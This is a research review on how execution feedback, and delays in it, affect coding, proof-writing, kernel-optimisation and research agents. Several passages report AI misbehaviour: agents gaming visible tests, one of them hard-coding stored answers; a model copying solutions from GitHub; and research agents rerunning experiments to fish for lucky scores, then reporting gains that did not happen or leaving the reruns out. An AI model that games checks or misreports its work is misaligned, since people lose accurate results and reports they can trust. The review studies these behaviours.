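A useful test needs a correct expected output and an input on which the faulty program fails. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured both properties on 170 faulty programs that already passed 50% to 95% of the benchmark's tests. They also introduced UTGen, a training method that has a model insert faults into correct programs. It keeps inputs on which the two versions give different outputs and uses the correct version's output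 as the expected output.

| Qwen2.5 model and method | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, task description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| 7B, asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| 7B, trained with UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| 32B, task description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| 32B, asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
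| 32B, trained with UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

Inputs that expose a subtle fault tend to be edge cases, whose correct outputs are harder to work out. When the 7B model saw the program and tried to break it, it found more of these inputs but got more of the expected outputs wrong. The 32B model found more of them without losing accuracy. Even after training, only about a third of its tests both exposed a fault and gave the correct expected output, and GPT-4o reached the same level without training.

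Showing the model the code made its tests more useful here, but less useful in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues asked the model to find an input on which the program fails, which discourages it from assuming that the program is right.

Their debugging loop, UTDebug, has two safeguards against bad tests. It asks the model for each expected output eight times and takes the most common answer, discarding the test if too few of the answers agree. It also generates three tests, uses one as feedback, and keeps a revision only if the program passes more of the three than before. Otherwise it restores the previous version, which the ExecCritic loop doesn't do.

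After three rounds on the 170 programs, the 32B model had repaired 45.3% with UTGen tests, 32.9% by criticising its own code without tests, and 22.9% with tests written from the task description alone. These weak tests therefore did 10 points worse than no tests. Many of them probably never triggered the fault, so the program passed them and the loop stopped too early. The cause was probably different in ExecCritic, because every program here was wrong at the start and the loop had no correct programs to break.

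Much of the gain depended on the safeguards. On a larger set of 325 faulty programs, the 7B model repaired 37.5% with UTGen tests and 23.1% without tests. Removing the restoring step lowered the UTGen result to 34.4%, and removing the vote on expected outputs lowered it to 26.2%. The vote also uses many extra calls to the model, so this comparison doesn't match computation either.

Generated tests can help even when the model doesn't repair its code. When Prasad and colleagues sampled ten fresh programs per problem and picked the one that passed the most UTGen tests, the 7B model's score on HumanEval+ rose from 81.6% to 88.0%. This result makes ExecCritic's lack of a resampling condition more important.

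### Passing the visible tests without solving the task

Accurate tests can still overstate progress if they cover only part of the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification also required.

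Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

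Most of these failures were not deliberate. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had built each feature separately, so a query that combined several of them failed. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring signs of cheating such as values copied from the visible tests. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, so the problem is much smaller by that standard. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that commercial coding agents gamed tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, though it had only nine ambiguous problems.

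One SpecBench run shows how much such behaviour can inflate a gain. The agent had to write a compiler, and an early version passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. Its visible score rose 44 points to 97%, while its hidden score fell 43 points to zero. The search procedure kept this version because its visible score was higher.

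More feedback did not reliably reduce the gap. It persisted with longer searches and sometimes widened. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Experiments that use the same tests for feedback and grading, such as Arimbur's, can't detect this kind of failure. There are fewer ways for it to happen in short functions than in a compiler, but the gains in those experiments are still best read as upper limits.

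Hidden tests are a safeguard only if the agent can't find the answers elsewhere. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. In a comparison with a one-shot system that has no internet access, the other 114 would have looked like a 16-point benefit of letting the model act.

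## Tasks where performance has to be measured: fast code, formal proofs and research

An agent fixing a bug can often tell that its patch is right by reading the code, which is probably one reason Claude Code and Codex did only slightly worse when they could not run the project's code. Reading is less useful for making a program faster, because speed depends on the chip and on what is already in its fast memory. In one of the experiments below, the same generated programs beat the standard version on 36% of tasks on one Nvidia chip and 47% on another.

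A weak test can pass a wrong program, but a formal proof checker examines every step, so the feedback loop never stops at a false pass. If execution feedback is especially valuable anywhere, it should be for fast code and formal proofs. AI research looks similar, because an agent can test an idea and measure the result.

### Faster programs for graphics chips

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave models 250 pieces of code that use PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asked for a faster replacement for each. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. The score is

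fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(kernel i is correct and its speedup exceeds p),

where N is the number of tasks, the speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 60 of 100 kernels are correct and 25 of those are faster than PyTorch, fast_0 is 60% and fast_1 is 25%.

Each method got ten model calls per task. Repeated sampling drew ten separate kernels. Refinement revised one kernel over ten turns, with one of three amounts of information in the prompt: the previous kernel alone, the kernel with its errors and running time, or all of that plus a profiler's breakdown of the running time. The table gives fast_1, the share of tasks where at least one of the ten kernels was correct and faster than PyTorch. Sampling and refinement therefore benefited equally from the final measurement.

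| Level and model | One kernel | Ten fresh kernels | Refinement, previous kernel only | With errors and running time | With profiler as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| 1, DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| 1, DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | – | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| 2, Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| 2, DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
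| 2, DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | – | 44% | 62% | 72% |
| 3, Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 14% |
| 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | – | 4% | 12% | 18% |

In the best-known result, R1's Level 2 score rose from 36% with a single answer to 72% when it revised its answer with feedback. Revising without feedback accounts for 8 of the 36 points, errors and running times for another 18, and the profiler for the last 10. This is much stronger evidence that a model used the content of its feedback than most of the placebo experiments gave. But the researchers did not draw repeated samples from R1 because its interface had no temperature setting, and ten fresh kernels might have produced part of the gain. V3's Level 2 score, for example, rose from 4% with one kernel to 37% with a hundred.

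For the other two models, the baseline is equal sampling, and the advantage of refinement is much less clear. Ouyang and colleagues count refinement as better in five of six cases, but they compare the best of three versions of refinement with a single version of sampling. Refinement with full feedback wins four of the six, ties one and loses one. Two of the wins are by a single point, and the loss is by 8 points, for V3 on Level 2. The profiler also lowered V3's Level 3 score from 22% to 14%, a difference of four tasks.

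Feedback mostly helped R1 get its kernels to run. Within ten turns, it produced a correct kernel for over 90% of the tasks on Levels 1 and 2. Nearly all the remaining failures were kernels that ran but gave wrong output, and the feedback on these errors was less detailed. *KernelBenchX* (2026), which covers 176 tasks on six GPUs, reports a similar limit. Refinement produced more working kernels, mainly through small local fixes, but the added kernels were weaker. The paper concludes that refinement works well for compiler errors but is not enough by itself to make kernels correct or fast.

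A longer search can do much better. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write, check and time kernels in a series of episodes. After each episode, the system condensed what the agent had learned into a short record and restarted from the original task, which limits anchoring on earlier code. On KernelBench's Level 2, the system beat PyTorch on 97% of tasks with one type of GPU and 95% with another. The baseline is PyTorch's ordinary, unoptimised mode, so the result shows what a system with feedback can achieve but not how much the feedback contributed. On the first GPU, the geometric mean speedup was 2.7, while a few very large speedups raised the arithmetic mean to 22.2.

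Zeng and colleagues also found that a kernel's speed in isolation, even when timed accurately, can be a poor guide to its effect on the full model. One of their kernels was much faster than the original when timed alone but slowed down the full model. Both versions had to load their inputs from slow memory in the isolated test, but in the full model the previous layer had just left those inputs in fast memory, so the original was already quick. Another kind of kernel can read past the end of its data without any visible error in isolation, then crash inside the model.

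The system therefore accepts a kernel only after timing it inside the model. It achieved speedups of 1.2 to 33 times over the unoptimised mode across ten language-model workloads. Results were mixed against kernels that experts had written for the same parts of the models.

Some searches have beaten experts. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training the model during the search, sped up a kernel from the protein-structure system AlphaFold by more than 15% compared with the best human version. The engineers who had set the task described its strategy as similar to that of the best human solutions but better executed. Because the baseline is human work, this result doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts either. The small, 7-billion-parameter agent in *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) had narrower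 gains, beating standard libraries only by merging operations that spend most of their time moving data.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean's messages are unusually informative. Here is an unfinished proof that, if a equals b, then a + 1 equals b + 1 and b equals a:

```lean
theorem example_pair (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) :
    a + 1 = b + 1 ∧ b = a := by
  constructor
  · rw [h]
```

The word `constructor` splits the claim into its two halves, and the last line proves the first half by replacing a with b. Lean rejects the proof with this message:

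```
unsolved goals
case right
a b : Nat
h : a = b
⊢ b = a
```

Lean's message lists the available facts and, after the ⊢ sign, the statement still to be proved. Adding the line `· exact h.symm`, which uses the assumption in reverse, completes the proof. When a step is invalid, Lean gives the position and the reason, while a failed unit test rarely locates a fault so precisely.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write whole proofs and to revise them after an error. In the reinforcement learning stage, half of the inputs were failed proofs to correct. MiniF2F is a set of high-school competition problems, and the table gives the share of its 244 test problems that were solved in at least one attempt. An attempt is either a single unrevised proof or a proof with up to two revisions.

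| Attempts per problem | 32B model, fresh proofs | 32B model, with revisions | 8B model, fresh proofs | 8B model, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| 128 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| 4,096 | 92.2% | – | 89.3% | – |

Revision adds about 2 points at 32 attempts, but each attempt with revision can produce up to three proofs. Revision and fresh sampling perform nearly equally when compared by number of proofs. For both models, 32 attempts with revision (at most 96 proofs) did about as well as 128 fresh proofs, and 1,024 attempts with revision (at most 3,072 proofs) did about as well as 4,096 fresh proofs.

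Revision looks better when the comparison is by tokens. An attempt with revisions could use up to 40,000 tokens and a fresh proof up to 30,000, so 32 attempts with revisions could use about as many tokens as 43 fresh proofs. The 32B model scored 88.1% with 32 fresh proofs and 89.8% with 64, so with the same token limit, revision leads by between 0.6 and 2.3 points, or at most six problems.

With up to five revisions and a limit of 128,000 tokens, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of problems, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 fresh proofs. That run could use as many tokens as about 137 fresh proofs, and 128 fresh proofs solved 90.5%. Revision therefore led by about 2 points at a roughly equal token budget. This lead is small, but it is hard to reach by sampling alone on a benchmark where results from fresh proofs had stopped improving.

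Lin, Tang and colleagues also removed the error messages while leaving the failed proofs in the prompt, and performance dropped significantly. In Li and Li's placebo experiment, by contrast, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gained nothing from Lean's real errors. Training likely explains the difference. *Compile to Compress* (2026) begins with a Lean prover that cannot correct itself. The project samples several proofs of each problem, pairs a failed proof with a successful one, and trains the prover to get from the first to the second. Training could also explain the drop in the Goedel result, since a model that has always had error messages in training may do worse without them simply because the prompt is unfamiliar.

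On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from a university competition, the 32B model solved 43 with 32 fresh proofs per problem and 57 when it could also revise. There is no figure for three times as many fresh proofs, but results from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover allow a rough estimate. That model solved 22 problems with 32 proofs each and 47 with 1,024, or about five more per doubling. At that rate, tripling the number of proofs would add about eight problems, fewer than the 14 that revision added. Revision may therefore help more on hard problems, though the rate used here comes from a different model.

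Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so feedback on the proof can't fix a mistranslated problem. When Lin, Tang and colleagues had people inspect a sample of unsolved problems from an existing training set, more than 80% were wrong translations of the original mathematics.

### Search guided by a score

Passing a test ends a repair loop. A numerical score lets the loop continue from the best program so far, and AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses scores in this way. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

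1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

The selection rule favours high scores but keeps some variety. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

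Novikov and colleagues tested what the loop contributed by running a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. Both versions used equal compute, so the baseline is close to resampling without feedback and keeping the best result. The full system did significantly better, on average over three runs, on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping).

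A simple calculation suggests why building on earlier programs can matter so much. Suppose a good program needs five independent improvements, each with a 10% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Writing the program from scratch each time would produce all five about once in 100,000 attempts. A search that finds them one at a time and keeps each one needs about ten attempts per improvement, or 50 in total. The improvements behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result took 15 successive changes. The advantage shrinks if the model can write most of the improvements at once, or if improving one part of the program makes another worse.

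On other problems, sampling has done nearly as well as elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without error, regardless of their scores, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

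The results were generally close, but they differed more on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a larger budget and more expert knowledge. This problem was also one of the two tasks in AlphaEvolve's ablation, so the two papers' findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a long search helps on some problems but not on others.

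How people set up a problem could matter more than the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in one problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated that problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

In another of their experiments, the score was unreliable. The programs were scaffolds for solving competition maths problems, and each search judged a scaffold by a few noisy evaluations. The searches tended to select scaffolds that had scored well by luck, and the winners did worse on new problems than a plain majority vote over several answers. More search makes this worse, because trying more scaffolds makes it more likely that one gets a high score by luck.

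### Rediscovering a research result

Agents faced the same problem in a more expensive experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The target was the gain over a strong existing method that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had been trained on the SDPO paper.

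On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably and achieved only 15% at equal training time. The improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported that it did.

Both agents could measure their results, and both misused the measurements. When their ideas did not work, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Even if a method has no effect, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline, assuming scores vary randomly around it in a bell curve. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

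Two newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's result, even though they probably knew the paper from training. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, although the method works. Its measurements may have been accurate for the code it had written, but a failed experiment doesn't show whether the idea or the implementation is at fault, whereas Lean identifies the faulty line in a proof.

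The experiment compared Sol only with a human method. It did not include a comparison with an agent without feedback or with an equal number of untested proposals, so the result does not measure how much feedback helped, though Sol might well have achieved nothing without it.

Results on other research tasks are similar. In PostTrainBench, agents had ten hours on one GPU to train a base model for a set of benchmarks. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* reports that the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. Those versions are also human work, made with far larger resources.

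AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or artificial data, and spent less than half of their budget for model calls. They received automated reviews that identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

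### How far accurate measurement explains the gains

When performance can be measured accurately, a system can pick the best of several independent samples as easily as the best of several revisions. This helps explain why the gains on KernelBench are large compared with a single answer but small or uneven compared with an equal amount of sampling. Whether revision adds more depends on whether the measurement helps the model work out what to try next. Lean's error messages often help in this way, and a trained prover gained a couple of points from them with roughly equal compute. AlphaEvolve's scores are less detailed, but they let the system build on earlier improvements, and its ablation is the best evidence here that a feedback loop can clearly beat resampling.

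In the research experiments, the agents also had to choose what to measure, tell real improvements from noise and decide when to retry a failed idea. Faster or cheaper experiments would have given Sol and Fable 5 more results, but their repeated runs suggest that they would have used some of the extra runs to look for lucky scores.

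## Whether feedback must be fast

Experiments so far have varied whether an agent gets feedback or how good the feedback is, but almost never how long it takes to arrive. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks, test results and total time, and change only the wait between submitting a program and receiving those results.

Most agents wait only a few seconds for feedback. In *ObsSpec* (2026), tool calls took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds to return, depending on the service that ran them. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.2 seconds for web searches and page visits, although the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. These measurements don't show what an hour's delay would do, so any estimate rests on a simple calculation and some indirect evidence.

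### Delay as a limit on attempts

Suppose an agent has total time T, spends time g drafting each program, and waits time d for the result before it starts the next one. The number of attempts is

N = T / (g + d),

rounded down. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten hours in total and five minutes of drafting per attempt, the results are:

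| Delay | Attempts | Success if p = 50% | Success if p = 10% | Success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.4% |
| 10 minutes | 40 | over 99.9% | 98.5% | 33.1% |
| 55 minutes | 10 | 99.9% | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 115 minutes | 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| 9 hours 55 minutes | 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Increasing the feedback delay from one minute to 115 minutes lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points on the easiest tasks and 59 points on the harder ones. The loss is small again on nearly impossible tasks, because if each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, even 100 attempts give only a 1% chance. Delay therefore lowers success most on tasks that are too hard to solve in a handful of attempts but feasible in a hundred.

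Very fast feedback has little advantage over fairly fast feedback. Cutting the delay from one minute to one second raises the number of attempts from 100 to only 119, because drafting takes nearly all the time.

Waiting for feedback does more harm when the total time barely covers one attempt. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) varied the time limit for coding agents that wrote tests. Raising it from 60 to 600 seconds increased the average pass rate of those tests from 10.5% to 92.4% in Java and from 5.5% to 91.4% in Python. Many of the failures at 60 seconds came from agents that ran out of time, and a minute of waiting would have used up their entire limit.

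The model also includes only one delay per attempt, whereas an agent working on a repository reads new output after nearly every step. Lin and colleagues found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, so a 115-minute delay on each run would add about 17 hours. The same delay on every file the agent opened would add about four days for 50 files.

Slow test results probably hurt a coding agent much less than slow access to files would, because an agent can always submit a patch without waiting for the tests, but it can't fix code it hasn't read. If the agent decides sensibly whether to wait, slow results should do no more harm than having none. Claude Code and Codex lost a few points at most when they could not run project code.

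### Checking several drafts at once

An agent can keep drafting programs while it waits for test results. If it submits a new draft every five minutes, it gets results for 97 drafts within ten hours when the delay is 115 minutes, compared with 119 when the delay is one minute. If each draft has a 10% chance of success, at least one success is nearly certain in either case.

Blind resampling generates new attempts without using feedback on earlier ones, so slow feedback barely affects it, apart from the wait for the first result. On short programs, it often does about as well as repair with the same compute, so an agent with slow feedback could switch to resampling and lose little performance.

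Delay does matter when each attempt has to build on the result of an earlier one. The program in the earlier example needs five improvements. If each draft has a 10% chance of making the next improvement, an agent with a one-minute delay, which can make 100 drafts one after another, has a 97.6% chance of making all five. An agent with a 115-minute delay gets only five rounds. With one draft per round, every draft has to succeed, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000.

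Parallel drafts recover much of this loss. If the second agent writes 30 drafts in parallel in every round and continues from the best one, each round succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or 95.8%, and all five succeed 80.5% of the time. This takes more computation, because the agent writes 150 drafts instead of 100. But parallel drafts can't replace rounds altogether. At two hours per round, the 15 successive changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result would take 30 hours no matter how many drafts ran at the same time, unless some drafts made several of the changes at once.

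Extra rounds can also be less useful because attempts depend on each other. Models in repair loops, for example, often return the same wrong program repeatedly. The formula then overestimates the harm from delay, because the attempts that the agent loses would have achieved little.

### Short and long tasks

On short programs, most of the gain from repair comes in the first one or two rounds. An agent with five attempts would get nearly all of that gain, so a delay of almost two hours would slow it down but only slightly reduce the number of tasks it solves.

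Longer tasks have more to correct, so waits for feedback can add up. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a 20-hour run in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to build a program that behaved like an existing one. In the first six hours, the agent passed an average of 0.69 more of the 949 hidden tests with each cycle of editing and testing. At that rate, passing 100 more tests would take about 145 cycles. If each cycle included a two-hour wait, the waiting alone would take 290 hours, or about 12 days. The agent could shorten this by making many edits before each test, especially to unrelated features, but it would then have to work out which edit had caused which failure.

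The gains in this run also came early, but over hours rather than in the first round or two. The program passed 706 tests after 10.5 hours and only 714 after 20. In the last six hours, it gained an average of 0.006 tests per cycle.

The agent still got results quickly in those last hours, but it no longer learned anything important from them. After six hours, its output matched the reference program exactly on all 34 examples supplied with the task. From then on it made up its own test inputs, and in the last six hours it spent 79% of its cycles fixing cases it had generated itself. It never returned to the features where most of the hidden failures were. A separate 4.3-hour run with several agents passed 143 of the 235 tests that this one failed, so it was possible to pass many of them.

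This is a single run on a single task, but the commercial agents in *When Agents Slow Down* also improved more slowly towards the end of very long sessions. On a long task, fast feedback seems to help a lot while it still reveals new faults, and very little afterwards.

### Consequences that arrive late

A test result means the same thing after two hours as after two seconds, but a delay makes the effects of a business decision harder to interpret, because the agent makes many other decisions in the meantime.

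In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. When a delivery to a restaurant falls short, the restaurant orders less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying about 2.5 times the wholesale price for emergency stock. It starts each morning with a fresh context and its own notes. Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

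Nine of the models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted this way. In 21.4% of these quarters, the model wrote down that falling orders were linked to its own short deliveries. In only 3.7% of the quarters, it also protected all six customers within three days. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 of one run and did not turn on the protection until day 71.

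In one run, a late consequence was easier to recognize because the model had, in effect, a control group. Gemini 4 Argon had protected two customers on day 2. By day 10, those two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the four unprotected customers had roughly halved. The model noticed the difference and protected those four that morning.

The models also failed to act on information they already had, so delay may not be the only reason for their poor results. In 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of that amount. The simulation did not vary how long the consequences took to appear, so we can't tell how much better the models would have done with faster feedback.

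Late information can still be useful. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gave agents outdated observations for two steps, then refreshed their view four actions later. On 65 tasks, the refresh raised success by 13.9 percentage points over no refresh. A refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.8 points, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. As in the placebo experiments, much of the benefit may come from the interruption itself.

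Delivering feedback earlier can do harm. *Async-RBench* (2026) compared passing helper agents' results to a main agent one at a time, as they came in, with passing them together in a batch. All nine systems did worse when results came one at a time, with an average success rate of 26.0%, compared with 29.7% for batches. In one data-recovery task, two agents that had succeeded with batches failed when results came one at a time. They opened the database before any report arrived, then invented records from assumptions instead of decoding the log. *Async-RBench* doesn't claim that the delivery method caused those two failures, but batching does prevent an agent from acting on the first fragment it receives.

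Delayed feedback may also cause overcorrection. In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), a program outside the models suggests each new estimate of a number by subtracting a multiple of an earlier error from the current one. Suppose an estimate is 10 too high and the program subtracts the full error. With no delay, the next estimate is exact. If the program uses the error from one round earlier, and the first two estimates are both 10 too high, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and so on without settling. But the models were told to follow the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show that agents overcorrect when they interpret late feedback themselves.

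None of these experiments passes the feedback through a person. Olausson and colleagues came closest, finding that human explanations of failed programs helped GPT-4 more than its own explanations did. A person can evidently add information as well as delay, so an experiment would need to measure the two effects separately.

### When the world keeps moving

A codebase usually doesn't change while an agent waits for a test, but in a fast game the situation changes before the agent responds, so even a short delay can be disastrous.

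Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, measured this in a shooting game where agents collect coins, avoid gun turrets and fight opponents. The game moved forward every quarter of a second, whether or not the agent was ready. They ran the open model Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware and added a fixed delay to each response. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over four versions of the game, each played 20 times.

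| Added delay | Average score | Effective action frequency | Shooting accuracy | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.74 | 27% | 242 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.29 | 0.49 | 25% | 226 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.18 | 0.20 | 14% | 195 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 0.12 | 0.08 | 7% | 136 seconds |

A three-second delay cut the agent's score by nearly two thirds. Nothing else about the agent changed, which is good evidence that the delay itself caused the loss. The same model scored 0.37 when the game paused for every decision, so its own response time of about 0.2 seconds had lowered its score only slightly.

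However, the delay also kept the agent from acting, because its character stood still while it waited for a response. With three seconds of added delay, the agent made a decision about every 3.2 seconds, or once every 13 game steps, which matches the effective action frequency of 0.08. ROAR did not test a condition in which the agent saw everything late but could keep moving and shooting, so its results can't show how much of the loss came from old information and how much from standing still.

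A rescue simulation suggests that it matters a great deal whether the environment pauses while a model thinks. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) had agents try to save valuable objects from fire, flood and wind. When the simulation kept running while the models thought, the average share of value saved fell for every language model, by 0.12 to 0.41, and the best of them saved 0.25 of the value. The models took only 4 to 11 actions per run, while a rule-based agent that decided instantly took 26.

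The researchers then had a language model write a list of goals in advance, so the agent could carry them out without waiting for a new decision each time. This agent took 20 actions and saved 0.40. Adding a second model that checked the current action in the background, and corrected it only when necessary, raised the amount saved to 0.44. The agent no longer had to stop for these checks, although they still arrived late.

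A slow model can also help a fast one by studying its failures between games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a smaller model built for quick decisions, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. The researchers then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. After two rounds, Jev scored 24.19 on new tasks, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

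Jev received slow feedback, but the teacher got fast feedback because it could return to a saved moment in a paused or slowed game, try different moves and see what happened. Jev also practised with draft instructions before the teacher finalised them. One round with both kinds of practice raised Jev's score to 19.35. When the teacher could only read the records of failed games, the score was 13.08, no better than before. Reviewing failures was therefore not enough, and improvement also required quick experiments.

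### Clear feedback and fast feedback

Outside games, most of the evidence on feedback loops is observational. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models on tasks that took skilled people from a second to 30 hours. Their newest model was o3, which is now far behind the best. They concluded from transcripts that agents struggled without clear feedback or an easy way to check an answer. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to guess a hidden function when every probe carried a penalty. In the delay model, such a penalty works much like a delay, since both limit the number of attempts.

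They also scored the longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 complications each task had. In some tasks, the agent can't readily check its answer before submitting. In others, the environment changes even if the agent does nothing, or it is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect. Each additional complication was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

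Slow feedback is not one of the 16 factors in the messiness score, which combines three factors that concern feedback with others such as novelty and the risk of irreversible mistakes. The researchers also chose factors that they expected to make tasks harder for models, which probably exaggerates the relationship between messiness and model performance. Models improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, but none of the tasks scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

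The collection includes seven eight-hour machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark, and most of them have a measurement that an agent can repeat as it works. In one, the agent has to make a training script faster and is scored on the script's running time. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run but can only do runs less than a fiftieth of the size, so it never sees how its settings perform in the large run. Across RE-Bench as a whole, o3 matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours in 40% of its attempts. The 40% figure combines tasks that have quick measurements with the one that doesn't, so it is little evidence of the value of fast feedback.

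In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between newer models' performance on tasks with easily verified results and their performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the six-day research experiment from the previous section, in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

Better feedback during the work is only one possible cause of such a divide. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that developers can also train models much more effectively on tasks that a computer can grade. A model trained on millions of automatically graded programs would be better at programming than at consulting even if it had only one attempt at each task.

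The divide also has more to do with how clear the feedback is than how fast it comes. The agents in the six-day experiment mostly responded to automated reviews by adding caveats, so getting the same reviews sooner would probably have made little difference.

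## What the results imply for withholding fast feedback as a safety measure

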